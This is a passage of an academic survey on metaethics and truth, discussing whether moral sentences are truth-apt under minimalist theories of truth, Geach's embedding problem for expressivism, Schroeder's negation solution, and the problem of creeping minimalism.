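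4. So no theory of truth can show by itself that moral sentences are truth-apt.

The first premise relies on Wright's own view that sincerely asserting a claim entails believing it. Jackson, Oppy and Smith think that truth-aptness is similarly connected to belief, and that anyone who understands these notions will recognise the connection. They think Wright was wrong to accept the connection between assertion and belief but leave it out of his conditions.

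The second premise is about how beliefs work. If Ann believes that it is raining, she will expect the streets to be wet, and she will take an umbrella if she also wants to stay dry. Her wish to stay dry has the opposite direction of fit, so it plays a different role.

One possible objection to the third premise is that if truth is not a substantial property, then the capacity to be true or false cannot be substantial either. Richard Holton answered this objection by comparing truth with winning a lottery. Even if there is no deep difference between a winning ticket and a losing one, there is a substantial difference between a lottery ticket and a person, who cannot be a winning or a losing ticket.

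Holton nevertheless doubts that the first premise is a truism. He divides it into two claims, that people who sincerely utter truth-apt sentences make assertions and that assertions express beliefs, and he thinks one can coherently question both. Hengst agrees that the claim about uttering sentences is not true of every possible language. If people in some community made assertions by pointing at sentences on a list, a visitor who read one of the sentences aloud would not have asserted anything by the rules of their language. But we can repair the claim by saying that a truth-apt sentence is one that speakers have some conventional way of using to make an assertion. Hengst regards the claim that assertions express beliefs as part of what assertion is. Someone who thought he could sincerely assert what he did not believe would not understand assertion.

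With this repair, a sentence can be truth-apt even if nobody believes it. "The moon is made of cheese" is truth-apt because English speakers could use it to express a belief, although none of them believes it. The repair connects the sentence to a kind of mental state without making its truth depend on anyone's opinion.

### The exchange in *Analysis*

In January 1994 the journal *Analysis* published four short papers on this question. In *Why expressivists about value should love minimalism about truth*, Smith (1994) called Boghossian and Wright's argument unsound, because meeting the two conditions is not enough to make a sentence truth-apt. Expressivists can therefore accept that truth is minimal and still deny that moral sentences can be true. They can say that moral judgments are connected with the will in a way that beliefs are not, so a person who judges stealing to be wrong has a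 kind of desire. On this view there is, strictly speaking, no belief that stealing is wrong.

Divers and Miller (1994), in *Why expressivists about value should not love minimalism about truth*, replied that Smith's argument uses "belief" in two senses. They took Smith to be arguing as follows:

1. If a sentence is minimally truth-apt, it expresses a minimal belief.
2. Moral sentences do not express robust beliefs, which are beliefs that cannot motivate anyone by themselves.
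3. So moral sentences are not even minimally truth-apt.

The conclusion does not follow, because moral sentences might express minimal beliefs without expressing robust ones. Divers and Miller granted that robustly truth-apt sentences would express robust beliefs, so an expressivist who is right about moral motivation could still deny that moral sentences are robustly truth-apt.

In *The Essence of Expressivism*, as in his review of Gibbard, Horwich (1994) advised expressivists to stop denying that moral claims can be true. If Horwich is right, Smith was defending a claim that expressivists don't need to make.

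Smith (1994), in *Minimalism, truth-aptitude and belief*, rejected the distinction between minimal and robust beliefs. Smith granted that we cannot tell which sentences are truth-apt without some theory of the mind, but denied having assumed any particular theory. Followers of David Hume hold that beliefs never motivate people without a desire, while their opponents think that some beliefs do. Both sides can accept that truth-apt sentences express beliefs, but they will then disagree about which sentences those are.

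This answers the charge that Smith used "belief" in two senses, but expressivists who follow Smith have another problem. They rely on a connection between truth and belief that anyone who understands the words is supposed to recognise. Ordinary speakers also say that Sam believes that stealing is wrong, and these expressivists have to deny that he does. They need a reason to trust common usage about the connection but not about Sam's belief. The conclusion that no theory of truth settles the question avoids this problem because it doesn't imply that there are no moral beliefs.

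After the exchange, Divers and Miller defended a minimalist conception of belief in *Platitudes and Attitudes* (1995). In the same year Wright acknowledged in a footnote that some readers had found his argument too quick, and observed that they shared Hume's view that belief does not motivate by itself. O'Leary-Hawthorne and Huw Price argued in *How to Stand Up for Non-Cognitivists* (1996) that we cannot infer cognitivism from the fact that people call moral claims true, even if truth is minimal.

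### Two grades of truth-aptness

Lenman and other philosophers have explored a compromise, on which moral sentences can be true or false in a minimal sense but not in a stricter one. This fits a common feeling that moral truths are real but less solid than truths of physics.

The compromise has to deal with mixed sentences such as "Grass is green and stealing is wrong". Its defenders can say that every strictly truth-apt sentence is also minimally truth-apt, so the mixed sentence is truth-apt in the minimal sense that its two halves share. They have more trouble explaining why some subjects allow only the minimal kind. If they say that sentences about grass express beliefs in the full sense and moral sentences do not, they accept much of Jackson, Oppy and Smith's position. They differ only in calling the minimal status of moral sentences a kind of truth-aptness.

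### Belief on the cheap

Neil Sinclair (2006) distinguishes two kinds of belief, rather than two kinds of truth-aptness. He calls any state of mind that a truth-apt sentence expresses a minimal belief, and he judges whether sentences are truth-apt by their grammar and the standards for their use. Moral sentences pass this test, so they express minimal beliefs. Robust beliefs have some further property, and the expressivist can say that moral beliefs lack it.

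If this is right, the demand that truth-apt sentences express beliefs becomes empty, because it requires only that a truth-apt sentence express whatever state of mind it expresses. Hengst notes that Sinclair expected this result. Sinclair's definition may also count too many states of mind as beliefs. "Bob is hiyo" passes the test of grammar and standards, so whatever state of mind a speaker expresses by calling out to Bob would count as the belief that Bob is hiyo. Sinclair could avoid this with a better test of truth-aptness, but the test could not be whether the sentence expresses a belief, because he defines belief in terms of truth-aptness.

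Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons offer a fuller account of moral belief, which they call cognitivist expressivism because it treats moral judgments as beliefs but denies that these beliefs describe the world. For them, a belief is a kind of commitment. Someone can be committed to Ann's helping Ben as something that is the case or as something that ought to be the case, and only the first commitment describes how things are. According to Schroeder, they hold that declarative sentences can express only states that share the rational and felt characteristics of belief.

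Horgan and Timmons therefore have to show that moral judgments resemble beliefs in these ways, which is harder than showing that moral sentences have the right grammar. Schroeder disputes the name "cognitivist", arguing that the only cognitivist part of their view is an account of "believes" that lets us say "Sam believes that stealing is wrong", which an expressivist who takes moral judgments to be desire-like could also provide. The objection seems right if calling a view "cognitivist" implies that moral judgments represent the world, but Horgan and Timmons deny that beliefs have to represent the world.

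### Truth conditions without descriptive belief

Beddor (2022), in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, proposes the reverse combination, in which moral sentences describe the world but moral beliefs are desire-like. Beddor starts from the linguists' theory of "ought" that causes trouble for error theorists. On this theory, "People ought to give to charity" is about what happens in the best situations. Beddor assumes that the speaker's context supplies the ranking of situations. Given that ranking, the sentence has an ordinary truth condition, as "Grass is green" does.

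On a standard analysis, "Ana believes that grass is green" is true if and only if grass is green in every situation compatible with what Ana believes. If we apply this analysis unchanged to "ought", Ana's moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs about what happens in the best situations. Beddor's new idea is that when we report a moral belief, we rank situations by the believer's own desires. Suppose that the only thing Ana wants for its own sake is for people's wellbeing to increase. Then she believes that people ought to give to charity if and only if, among the situations compatible with what she believes, those that best promote wellbeing are ones in which people give.

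In Beddor's theory, Ana's moral beliefs depend on the desires she actually has. Beddor imagines that Ana's psychoanalyst wrongly persuades her that she cares only about accumulating possessions. On her way home, Ana sees a child drowning in a pond. She could easily save the child, but doing so would ruin her clothes. If her moral beliefs depended on what she thinks she wants, she would believe that she ought to let the child drown. Beddor's theory implies that she believes she ought to save the child, which is what her actual desires move her to do.

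On this theory, "People ought to give to charity" has a truth condition even though believing it consists partly in wanting certain things. If the theory is coherent, a sentence can be true or false without expressing a state whose whole role is to represent the world. But Beddor assumes, mainly for convenience, that the speaker's context supplies the ranking. Anyone who keeps this assumption faces much the same difficulty about disagreement as subjectivists. The theory also needs an account of which desires are moral, since a person may want knowledge for its own sake without thinking that morality requires anybody to pursue it. Beddor mentions several possible answers, including a link with guilt and blame, but does not choose between them.

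### Does belief explain truth-aptness?

Sinclair can agree with Jackson, Oppy and Smith that every truth-apt sentence expresses a belief, but they disagree about whether belief explains truth-aptness or the reverse. For Sinclair, a sentence is truth-apt because of its grammar and the standards for its use, and a state of mind counts as a belief because a truth-apt sentence expresses it. If belief explains truth-aptness instead, a state of mind is a belief because of its role in a person's thinking, and a sentence is truth-apt because speakers use it to express such a state. Accepting both explanations would be circular.

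Whether truth-aptness or belief is explained first matters a great deal to expressivists. If truth-aptness is explained first, they can show that moral sentences are truth-apt and conclude from that alone that the sentences express beliefs. If belief is explained first, they have to show that disapproval, or whatever state they take moral sentences to express, plays the role of a belief before they can claim that moral sentences can be true.

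Hengst, an expressivist, argues that it makes sense to ask whether certain sentences are true because people use them to tell each other what they believe. On this view, "Ouch!", "Shut the door!" and "Bob is hiyo" cannot be true because nobody uses them to express beliefs. Nor is a sentence's form essential. If the speakers of some language used the words "Close the door" to express the belief that the door is closed, those words would be true when the door was closed.

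Children seem to learn which sentences can be true from word order, without checking whether each sentence expresses a belief. Hengst replies that word order is a convenient marker that speakers have adopted for the sentences they use to make assertions. It helps children recognise these sentences but does not make them capable of truth.

Hengst also thinks that Gibbard's test is too weak. Suppose we use "Bob is hooray" to express approval of Bob and "Bob is boo" to express disapproval. People can disagree in these attitudes, and both sentences are declarative, but Hengst doubts that we can make sense of believing that Bob is hooray. An expressivist may not be convinced. If we used "hooray" in all the ways we use "good", arguing about whether Bob was hooray and changing our minds when we learned more about him, it might come to seem like an ordinary word for a good person. Expressivists think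 that "good" already works in roughly this way.

A further reason to doubt that truth can be explained without belief comes from Frank Ramsey's account, on which a belief is true if it is a belief that things are a certain way, and things are that way. Gert, in *Is Base-Jumping Wrong?*, agrees with P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans that we do not fully understand this account until we know what beliefs and assertions are. This does not show that belief is the more basic notion, because we might not be able to explain belief without mentioning truth. Hengst accepts that truth-aptness, assertion and belief are so closely related that his way of ordering them may not be the only coherent one.

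### What moral motivation could show

If belief comes first, evidence about the psychology of moral judgment is relevant to moral truth. Philosophers have paid most attention to motivation. As Björnsson and McPherson explain in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, judging that we morally ought to do something seems closely connected to being motivated to do it. Hume's followers hold that only desire-like states can motivate by themselves. Together these claims suggest that moral judgments involve desire-like states.

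We could test whether moral judgment requires motivation by looking for people who sincerely judge that they ought to help others but are not moved at all, perhaps because they are severely depressed. If such people exist, a moral judgment can occur without motivation, as we would expect if it were an ordinary belief. Expressivists could reply that the judgment is a state that normally motivates and that depression blocks its effect. They could also doubt that the person still makes the judgment sincerely. To answer this second objection, we would need evidence of sincerity that did not depend on whether the person acts.

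We could also study what happens when people change their minds. Suppose an argument convinces Sam that eating meat is wrong, and he promptly stops eating it. If we could show that no earlier desire, such as a wish to do whatever is right, explains the change, then his new judgment seems to have motivated him by itself. Hume's followers would conclude that the judgment is not a belief, while their opponents would conclude that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. We therefore cannot use Sam's case to decide whether "Eating meat is wrong" is truth-apt until we decide whether Hume was right about belief, which is Smith's point about the need for a theory of the mind.

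Hengst raises a problem for the view that moral judgments are merely desires. Hume's followers think that people act only when they have both a belief and a desire. On that theory, a moral judgment that can motivate by itself cannot be just a desire, because a desire alone is not enough. A moral judgment that motivates only together with a separate desire cannot be just a desire either, because it supplies the belief. So the theory of motivation that expressivists have used against moral belief also counts against the idea that moral judgments are only desires. Hengst discusses several replies and leaves open whether any succeeds.

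Beddor's story about Ana suggests a more specific test. We could look for people who are mistaken about what they want and see whether their moral opinions match their real desires or the desires they think they have. If their opinions matched their real desires, this would support the view that moral beliefs are desire-like. But it would not show that moral sentences lack truth conditions, because on Beddor's theory they still have truth conditions.

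## Whether disquotation can explain moral argument

People reason with moral sentences, and a theory of moral language should explain why some of their arguments are valid. If "Stealing is wrong" can be true or false, then by the T-sentence, anyone who condemns stealing can call it true. Explaining moral reasoning has been the biggest problem for expressivists, and many of them have hoped that disquotation would solve it too.

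### Tormenting the cat

The trouble began with the British philosopher Peter Geach. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, imagines a father who reasons like this:

1. If it is bad to do a thing, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid, since nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion. But suppose that to call something bad is to condemn it, as Ayer and others thought. In line 2 the father condemns tormenting the cat. In line 1 he condemns nothing, and even someone who sees no harm in tormenting cats could accept that line. If the act of condemning gives "bad" its meaning, the word has one meaning in line 2 and another in line 1. The argument would then equivocate, like one that uses "bank" first for the side of a river and then for a lender.

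Geach credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying principle that a thought can occur asserted or unasserted without changing its content. In an earlier article, *Ascriptivism* (Geach 1960), Geach had distinguished calling a thing bad from predicating "bad" of it. Someone who says "If gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad" predicates "bad" of gambling but does not call it bad. Geach thought that we have to explain calling a thing bad in terms of predicating "bad" of it, and that theories like Ayer's try to do the reverse.

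Geach's objection also applies to a deflationist who explains "true" only by what we do when we call something true. Some philosophers held that to call a policeman's statement true is to corroborate it. But a person who says "If the policeman's statement is true, the motorist was speeding" is not corroborating it.

R. M. Hare answered in 1970 that words can keep their meaning inside longer sentences even if the longer sentences do something different. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but nobody concludes that "green" changes its meaning when we add "not". The meaning of the longer sentence only has to depend in a regular way on the meanings of its parts. Expressivists have generally accepted this reply, which clears them of inconsistency. They still have to say what attitude someone expresses by a conditional about tormenting the cat, and show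 that this makes the argument valid.

### A short explanation of validity

Disquotation seems to make this work unnecessary. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, which is why McDonald thought that moral sentences must be capable of truth. Deflationists say they are. On the simplest logical treatment, a conditional is true unless its first part is true and its second part is not. So if "Tormenting the cat is bad" and the conditional about the cat are both true, the conclusion must be true. This explanation does not mention attitudes.

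To see how much it explains, we can write out what it says:

> If "Tormenting the cat is bad" is true, and "If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your brother to torment it is bad" is true, then "Getting your brother to torment it is bad" is true.

The T-sentences allow us to remove the quotation marks:

> If tormenting the cat is bad, and if tormenting the cat is bad then getting your brother to torment it is bad, then getting your brother to torment it is bad.

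This is correct, but it is another conditional with moral sentences inside it. To understand it, we must already know what "bad" contributes to an "if" clause, which is what Geach asked expressivists to explain. Someone who understands moral conditionals can use the T-sentences to show that the father's argument preserves truth, but the T-sentences do not help an expressivist explain what those conditionals mean.

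### Accosting Bob

Dreier (1996), in *Expressivist embeddings and minimalist truth*, makes this difficulty vivid with "hiyo", the adjective that speakers use only to accost people. Kalderon (2006), in *Groundwork for a Nonconcessive Expressivism*, discusses an argument of Dreier's that contains it:

1. If a dingo is nearby, then Bob is hiyo.
2. A dingo is nearby.
3. So Bob is hiyo.

The argument has the right form. We can write a T-sentence for each line, and we can say that line 1 is true unless a dingo is nearby and Bob is not hiyo. But we still have no idea what it would be to accept line 1. Dreier thinks this is obviously because nobody can infer an act of accosting. If a dingo is nearby, we may have good reason to shout to Bob, but the shout is a response to the dingo, not a conclusion drawn from its presence.

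The sentence "'Bob is hiyo' is true if and only if Bob is hiyo" gives a truth condition only to someone who knows what it is for Bob to be hiyo. A truth condition stated with the T-schema has only the meaning of the original sentence, and "Bob is hiyo" has too little. If "Stealing is wrong" has enough meaning to appear in arguments, that meaning must come from something other than the T-schema.

### What "wrong" has that "hiyo" lacks

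Horwich doubts that inference is the problem. Kalderon quotes a manuscript in which Horwich asks what is to stop us from deciding to apply the usual rules of deduction to sentences containing "hiyo". Kalderon agrees that we could make up such a game, but points out that we could also play it with lines from Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The players would pass from "If 'tis brillig, the mome raths outgrabe" and "'Tis brillig" to "The mome raths outgrabe" without inferring anything. In a real inference, accepting the premises rules out rejecting the conclusion, whereas accosting somebody with "hiyo" does not rule out anything in this way.

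Horwich thinks the basic difference between "ought" and "hiyo" is that people can disagree about what ought to be done but not about whether Bob is hiyo. Gibbard gave a similar answer. Horwich adds that opposed beliefs clash because they tend to produce opposed desires, and suggests that the attitudes we express with "ought" clash in the same way. Kalderon doubts that a clash of desires is enough for disagreement. Bernice may want to accost Bob while Edgar wants her not to, yet they may not disagree about anything.

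Kalderon also observes that people's attitudes can change without their changing their minds. Edgar listened to the heavy metal band Motörhead in his youth and prefers the composer Alfred Schnittke in middle age, but he need not think his younger self was wrong about Motörhead. If disapproval were like musical taste, someone who stopped disapproving of gambling would not have changed her mind about whether it is wrong. Nor could an argument have led her to a new opinion, since people change their minds when an argument leads them to accept a conclusion they used to reject.

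"Wrong" clearly differs from "hiyo" in that we disagree about what is wrong, give reasons, and change our minds when the reasons are good. This explains why moral words can appear in arguments, but it does not tell us what the conditional about the cat means. An expressivist also has to show that "wrong" behaves like this because of the attitude it expresses, and not because it describes something, which is difficult even for simple sentences containing "not".

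### Where to put "not"

Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, builds on an observation by Nicholas Unwin. There are three places to insert "not" in "Ben thinks that stealing is wrong":

- Ben does not think that stealing is wrong.
- Ben thinks that stealing is not wrong.
- Ben thinks that not stealing is wrong.

"Ben does not think that stealing is wrong" may be true because Ben has no opinion. "Ben thinks that stealing is not wrong" means that he thinks stealing is permissible, and "Ben thinks that not stealing is wrong" means that he thinks it is obligatory. But for an expressivist, to think that stealing is wrong is to disapprove of stealing, and "Ben disapproves of stealing" has only two places for "not". We can say that Ben does not disapprove of stealing or that he disapproves of not stealing, but neither means that he thinks stealing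 is not wrong.

Expressivists have usually filled the gap with a second attitude, tolerance, and then have to explain why disapproving of stealing is inconsistent with tolerating it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when their contents are, as with the beliefs that grass is green and that it is not. Disapproval and tolerance of stealing have the same content, so we cannot explain their inconsistency in this way. Sentences containing "and" seem to need another attitude, their negations yet another, and so on without end. Schroeder argues that Gibbard, Dreier, and Horgan and Timmons all assume the inconsistencies they need to explain.

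"Grass is green" causes no such trouble, because the belief that grass is green consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green. We can therefore put "not" between them. Schroeder proposes to divide disapproval in the same way, into a general attitude that he calls "being for" and something that a person is for doing. Disapproving of stealing could be being for blaming people who steal. This gives us three places for "not":

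- Ben is not for blaming people who steal.
- Ben is for not blaming people who steal.
- Ben is for blaming people who do not steal.

Being for two things is inconsistent when nobody could do both, just as two intentions conflict when nobody could carry out both. This explains why nobody can consistently think both that stealing is wrong and that it is not, because that would require being for blaming thieves and for not blaming them.

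### The cat again

We can now work through the father's argument, replacing his general premise with its instance about the cat. Suppose someone accepts both premises and denies the conclusion. This person is then for doing three things:

1. Blaming people who torment the cat. (This comes from accepting "Tormenting the cat is bad".)
2. Not blaming people who torment the cat without also blaming people who get their little brothers to torment it. (This comes from accepting the conditional.)
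3. Not blaming people who get their little brothers to torment it. (This comes from denying the conclusion.)

Nobody can be in all three states at once, because anyone who blames the tormentors and excuses those who put their brothers up to it does what the second line excludes. The three states are therefore inconsistent, although any two of them are consistent.

The word "bad" contributes blaming on each line. "Not" turns being for doing something into being for not doing it, and "and" turns being for each of two things into being for doing both. We can then define "if" by reading "If A, then B" as "Not both A and not B". None of the steps relies on the word "true". Geach's own first premise is more general, because it covers every "thing" one might do, and Schroeder's article leaves open whether the solution extends to such generalisations.

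### Truth after logic

Schroeder (2009), in *How to Be an Expressivist about Truth*, extends expressivism to the word "true". Suppose we identify the proposition that tormenting the cat is bad with what one is for in accepting it, which is blaming people who torment the cat. To think that a proposition of this kind is true is to be for doing what it consists in. So thinking it true that tormenting the cat is bad is being for blaming the tormentors, and so is thinking that tormenting the cat is bad. An expressivist can therefore explain why nobody can consistently deny a T-sentence, whereas many deflationists simply assume that T-sentences hold.

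The short explanation of validity was an attempt to derive the validity of moral arguments from truth. Schroeder works in the opposite order, starting with the inconsistency of accepting the premises while denying the conclusion. Since we can replace any sentence with the claim that it is true, he concludes that it is also inconsistent to deny that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion.

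The same reasoning applies to people who are undecided about eating meat, whom the quick route to moral truth leaves out. They cannot consistently deny that eating meat is either wrong or not wrong, so on Schroeder's account they cannot consistently deny that either "Eating meat is wrong" or "Eating meat is not wrong" is true.

We may be unable to deny a claim without having to accept it, and Schroeder uses this difference to deal with the liar paradox. We can neither accept nor deny a sentence that states its own untruth. For both this sentence and its T-sentence, he recommends a third attitude, rejection, which differs from being undecided. He goes further with ordinary arguments, suggesting that because we cannot consistently deny that the father's argument preserves truth, we should accept that it does. However, someone who rejected every moral sentence, as we should reject the liar,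 could consistently reject this claim too. The account therefore works only for people who already treat moral sentences as fit to accept or deny.

### What the solution costs

Moral and non-moral sentences can be combined, as in "If stealing is wrong, Ben will apologise". If one rule for "if" is to cover both parts, ordinary beliefs must also be states of being for something. Schroeder suggests that to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green, which means treating this as settled when deciding what to do.

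Even this is not quite enough, because the negation of "proceeding as if grass is green" is only "not proceeding as if grass is green", and a person with no view on whether grass is green could be for that. Schroeder therefore gives each sentence two things to be for. For "Grass is green", these are proceeding as if grass is green and not proceeding as if grass is not green. If we negate both, we get not proceeding as if grass is green and proceeding as if it is not, which is what the belief that grass is not green requires.

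The technique is ingenious, but it commits expressivists about "wrong" to an unusual theory of what it is to believe anything, including that grass is green. They also have to accept an expressivist theory of "true" that applies to physics and arithmetic as well as ethics. Tense and words such as "must" need further work. Schroeder is not an expressivist and does not think the technique is worth these drawbacks. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Being For* argues that this appears to be the only plausible version of expressivism and that it faces serious problems.

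### "Might" and "if"

Schroeder finds expressivism more promising outside ethics. *Hard Cases for Combining Expressivism and Deflationist Truth* (Schroeder 2010) introduces the approach with an example from the 2010 World Cup final. Sam stops watching in the 115th minute and comes to believe that penalty kicks decided the match, but Spain scored in the 116th minute and won. If Sam says that the match was decided on penalties, he is wrong about football but not about English. Schroeder concludes that the rules of a language permit us to assert a sentence when we believe what it says, whether or not it is true. A semantic theory can then give the meaning of a sentence by describing what it is to believe that sentence.

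The example does not favour expressivism over its rivals, because we can also use a truth-conditional theory to work out what Sam has to believe. For ordinary sentences, we need only put "Sam believes that" in front of the truth condition. The two approaches differ when believing something does not consist in being confident that the world is a certain way. To think that Jack might be in Buellton, California, we need only give some probability to his being there. A dog may wait by your chair because it thinks you might give it a treat, although it has no thoughts about what its evidence leaves open. Similarly, to think that the party will be noisy if Max is there is to be confident, on the supposition that he is there, that it will be noisy.

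A case about Sherlock Holmes supports this treatment of conditionals. Somebody committed a murder with an air rifle, and there are three suspects, including Moriarty. Watson believes that only one of them had an air rifle, so he accepts "If Moriarty had an air rifle, he is the murderer". Holmes knows that two of them had one and denies the conditional. Suppose that Holmes finds all three equally suspicious. Then, on the assumption that Moriarty had an air rifle, Holmes should be 50% confident that he is the murderer. If that is his confidence in the conditional, and he is almost certain of its negation, the two add up to nearly 150%. Confidence in a proposition and its negation cannot total more than 100%, so Holmes's confidence in the conditional does not seem to be confidence in any proposition. Schroeder calls this a fairly weak result, because it assumes that Holmes can be more confident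 that the conditional is false than he is in "If Moriarty had an air rifle, he is innocent". He notes that other proofs, beginning with one by David Lewis in 1976, do not need this assumption.

These cases are hard for deflationists because we usually apply "true" to propositions. If there is no proposition that Jack might be in Buellton, it is unclear what we are calling true when we say "It is true that Jack might be in Buellton". Dorothy Edgington concluded that conditionals are neither true nor false, and that we should not explain the validity of arguments containing them in terms of truth preservation. But if she is right, "true" is much less useful than deflationists think. When we learn that everything Jill believes is true and that Jill believes Max might be at the party, we expect to be able to infer that Max might be there.

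Schroeder's solution is to separate two jobs that philosophers have given to propositions. Propositions are what we believe, assert and call true, and "Jack might be in Buellton" expresses one. Probabilities apply instead to what he calls representational contents, which this sentence lacks. An expressivist can then call "might" claims true and keep the reasons for treating them differently from claims about grass.

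This removes the conceptual obstacle, but Schroeder acknowledges that technical ones remain. Expressivists have trouble with reports such as "Sam believes that Jack might be in Buellton", and with the fact that people can be more or less confident that something is true. The second problem also affects ethics, since someone can be fairly sure, but not certain, that eating meat is wrong. Conditionals matter to Geach's problem too, because the father's first premise is one. In the worked example, "if" meant "not both", so if Edgington is right about "if", the example shows only that a simplified version of the father's argument is valid.

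### One theory for the whole language

Critics of expressivism often ask for more than a solution to one puzzle about "if". Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, argues that moral words need the same kind of semantic theory as the rest of the language. "Four good nurses helped" combines mathematical, evaluative and descriptive words, and we can join almost any two statements with "and", "or" or "if", so the meanings of all these words have to fit together. Williamson thinks expressivists who respond to Geach without such a theory "look hopelessly amateurish". The charge does not apply to Schroeder, who works out the rules in detail, though not yet for the whole language.

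Truth-conditional theories, of which Davidson's programme was an early example, meet the demand more easily. The kind Williamson favours assigns every expression a function from possible worlds. The function for "is bad" gives, for each world, the set of things that are bad there, and the function for a whole sentence gives "true" or "false". On the simplest treatment, the rule for "if" depends only on whether the sentences it connects are true, so it works the same way for moral sentences as for any others. The conclusion of the father's argument is true in every world where both premises are true. Linguists already use the same framework for "ought" and "might".

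Williamson thinks that the success of such theories encourages moral realism, because any moral word can occur in a true sentence. If "Stealing is wrong" is not true, its negation is. He adds that the framework does not require moral truth to be independent of minds. The framework also raises Silk's puzzle, because it does not distinguish a moral claim that is true in every possible world from a mathematical truth. Williamson accepts this and attributes the difference to how we think and speak.

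These theories do not fully escape Dreier's objection. We could also assign "hiyo" a function from worlds to sets of people. "Bob is hiyo" would then obey every rule of the theory, and the argument about the dingo would be valid. But the choice of function would be arbitrary, because the practice of accosting people gives us no reason to prefer one over another. A truth-conditional theory of "wrong" therefore needs something in the way people use the word that determines one function. A realist may say that people use it to pick out a property that acts have. An expressivist may say that they use it to express disapproval, and can adopt the framework's rules for "if" and "not" if disapproval is enough to determine which acts belong in the set.

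## What separates realists from expressivists once both call moral claims true

Suppose an expressivist uses the ordinary rules for "if" and "not", has explained how disapproval determines which acts count as wrong, and, like Gibbard, calls "Stealing is wrong" true. A realist also calls it true. In 2004 Dreier asked what the two still disagree about, and called this the problem of creeping minimalism. "Minimalism" here means reading a word in the deflationary way. It creeps because the reading that works for "true" seems to work equally well for the other words realists use to state their view.

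### The realist's vocabulary

A realist can say several things about stealing that an expressivist was once expected to deny. Each has a deflationary reading:

- "It is true that stealing is wrong" amounts to "Stealing is wrong".
- "It is a fact that stealing is wrong" is another way of saying that "Stealing is wrong" is true, so it also amounts to "Stealing is wrong".
- "Stealing has the property of being wrong" again says only that stealing is wrong. Similarly, as Copp (2001) notes in *Realist-Expressivism*, a deflationist may take talk of a property of rightness to mean only that some things are right.
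- "Sam believes that stealing is wrong" says that Sam is disposed to affirm sentences to that effect. This is Copp's example of a deflationary reading of "belief", and it is close to Sinclair's minimal belief.
- "The sentence 'Stealing is wrong' represents stealing as wrong" says that the sentence is true if and only if stealing is wrong, which is its T-sentence.

An expressivist who disapproves of stealing can accept every line about stealing, and can accept the line about Sam if he talks in the right way.

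Blackburn calls this position quasi-realism. Golub writes in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* that quasi-realists still think their view is better than realism, because it explains why moral judgments move people to act and avoids awkward questions about what moral facts are and how anyone could know them. If their view turns out to be realism under another name, it cannot have these advantages over realism.

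Realists can also accept the expressivist claim that moral sentences express attitudes, so that claim does not separate the two views. Copp combines it with realism. In an example from Frege, someone who calls a dog a "cur" describes it as a mongrel and also conveys contempt for it. Copp thinks moral words are similar. A person who says "Stealing is wrong" states a belief that may be true and also conveys that she subscribes to a standard against stealing.

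### Stronger words

A realist may reply that she means "true" and "property" in a stronger sense than the expressivist does. Many deflationists answer that there is no stronger sense. They find the correspondence theory unintelligible, not just mistaken, because they cannot make out what it takes "true" to add to the claim that stealing is wrong. If the stronger sense is what separates the two views, a realist can understand the difference but an expressivist who is a deflationist of this kind cannot.

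Copp reports that Field, in 1994, distinguished realists from expressivists using the idea of an "objectively correct" norm. Suppose one norm forbids eating meat and another permits it. A realist thinks one of them is objectively correct, while an expressivist simply accepts one and rejects the other. But an expressivist who condemns eating meat will also say that the norm against it is correct, and would be correct whatever norms people accepted. If "objectively" means more than this, Field's test needs an account of what else it means.

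Copp would rather start with ordinary words such as "green". He asks whether "wrong" plays the same role in sentences as these words do, and whether it refers to something with the same metaphysical status, which he calls a robust property. An advantage of this approach is that nominalists can use it too. They deny that there are properties at all, on some understandings of the word, but they can still ask whether "wrong" is on a par with "green". Copp admits that the proposal is vague. Its weakness is that a thoroughgoing deflationist reads "property" in the same thin way for both words, and so agrees that they are on a par. To find a difference, we would have to say what greenness does that wrongness does not.

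### Dreier's test

According to Dreier, realists use moral properties to explain what people are thinking, and expressivists do not. If Sam believes that stealing is wrong, a realist says that his belief consists in a certain relation to stealing and to wrongness. An expressivist says, without mentioning wrongness, that Sam disapproves of stealing or plans to avoid it. She may add that stealing really has the property of being wrong, but that is a moral claim, and her account of Sam's state of mind is complete without it.

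This fits what expressivists have said about their project. *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions* (Schroeder 2011) describes it as giving up the question of what it is for something to be wrong and asking instead what it is to think it wrong. The test also still works on the deflationary readings, because an expressivist can call any number of moral claims true without using wrongness to explain moral thought.

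False beliefs cause trouble for Dreier's test, as Matthew Chrisman pointed out in 2008. If Sam falsely believes that whistling is wrong, a realist cannot explain what Sam believes by citing the fact that whistling is wrong, because there is no such fact. She can say instead that wrongness exists, because other acts have it, and that Sam mistakenly attributes it to whistling. An error theorist cannot say this, since she thinks nothing has that property. She therefore has to explain moral thought without moral facts, which puts her in the same group as expressivists on Dreier's test. Yet she agrees with realists, not expressivists, about what kind of state a moral judgment is.

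The failure suggests that the test picks out the wrong difference, although we could reply that it was meant only to separate expressivists from realists, and that error theorists are not realists. Expressivists differ from both realists and error theorists on whether moral thought tries to describe moral properties, which is a separate question from whether those properties exist.

### What moral claims are about

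Matthew Simpson (2018) therefore moved the test from properties to representation, which includes truth, reference and what a sentence is about. An expressivist can say that "Stealing is wrong" is about stealing and whether it is wrong, just as "Grass is green" is about grass and whether it is green, even though it seems natural to say that the sentence is about wrongness only for a realist. Described this way, the sentence's subject matter does not separate the two sides.

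Simpson asks whether the subject matter of "Stealing is wrong" explains anything. For realists and error theorists, the sentence means what it does because "wrong" stands for a certain property, or is meant to. For expressivists, the sentence gets its meaning from people's use of it to express disapproval, and only then can we add, trivially, that it is about whether stealing is wrong.

On Michael Ridge's theory, which Golub describes, "You ought to give to charity" means that any acceptable standard of practical reasoning would recommend giving. A realist can agree, but would presumably say that "acceptable" refers to a property, acceptability. Ridge instead explains the word by describing the state of mind of someone who judges a standard acceptable, which is a kind of practical stance. Ridge and the realist could therefore assign the same truth conditions to every moral sentence and disagree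 only about why the sentences have them.

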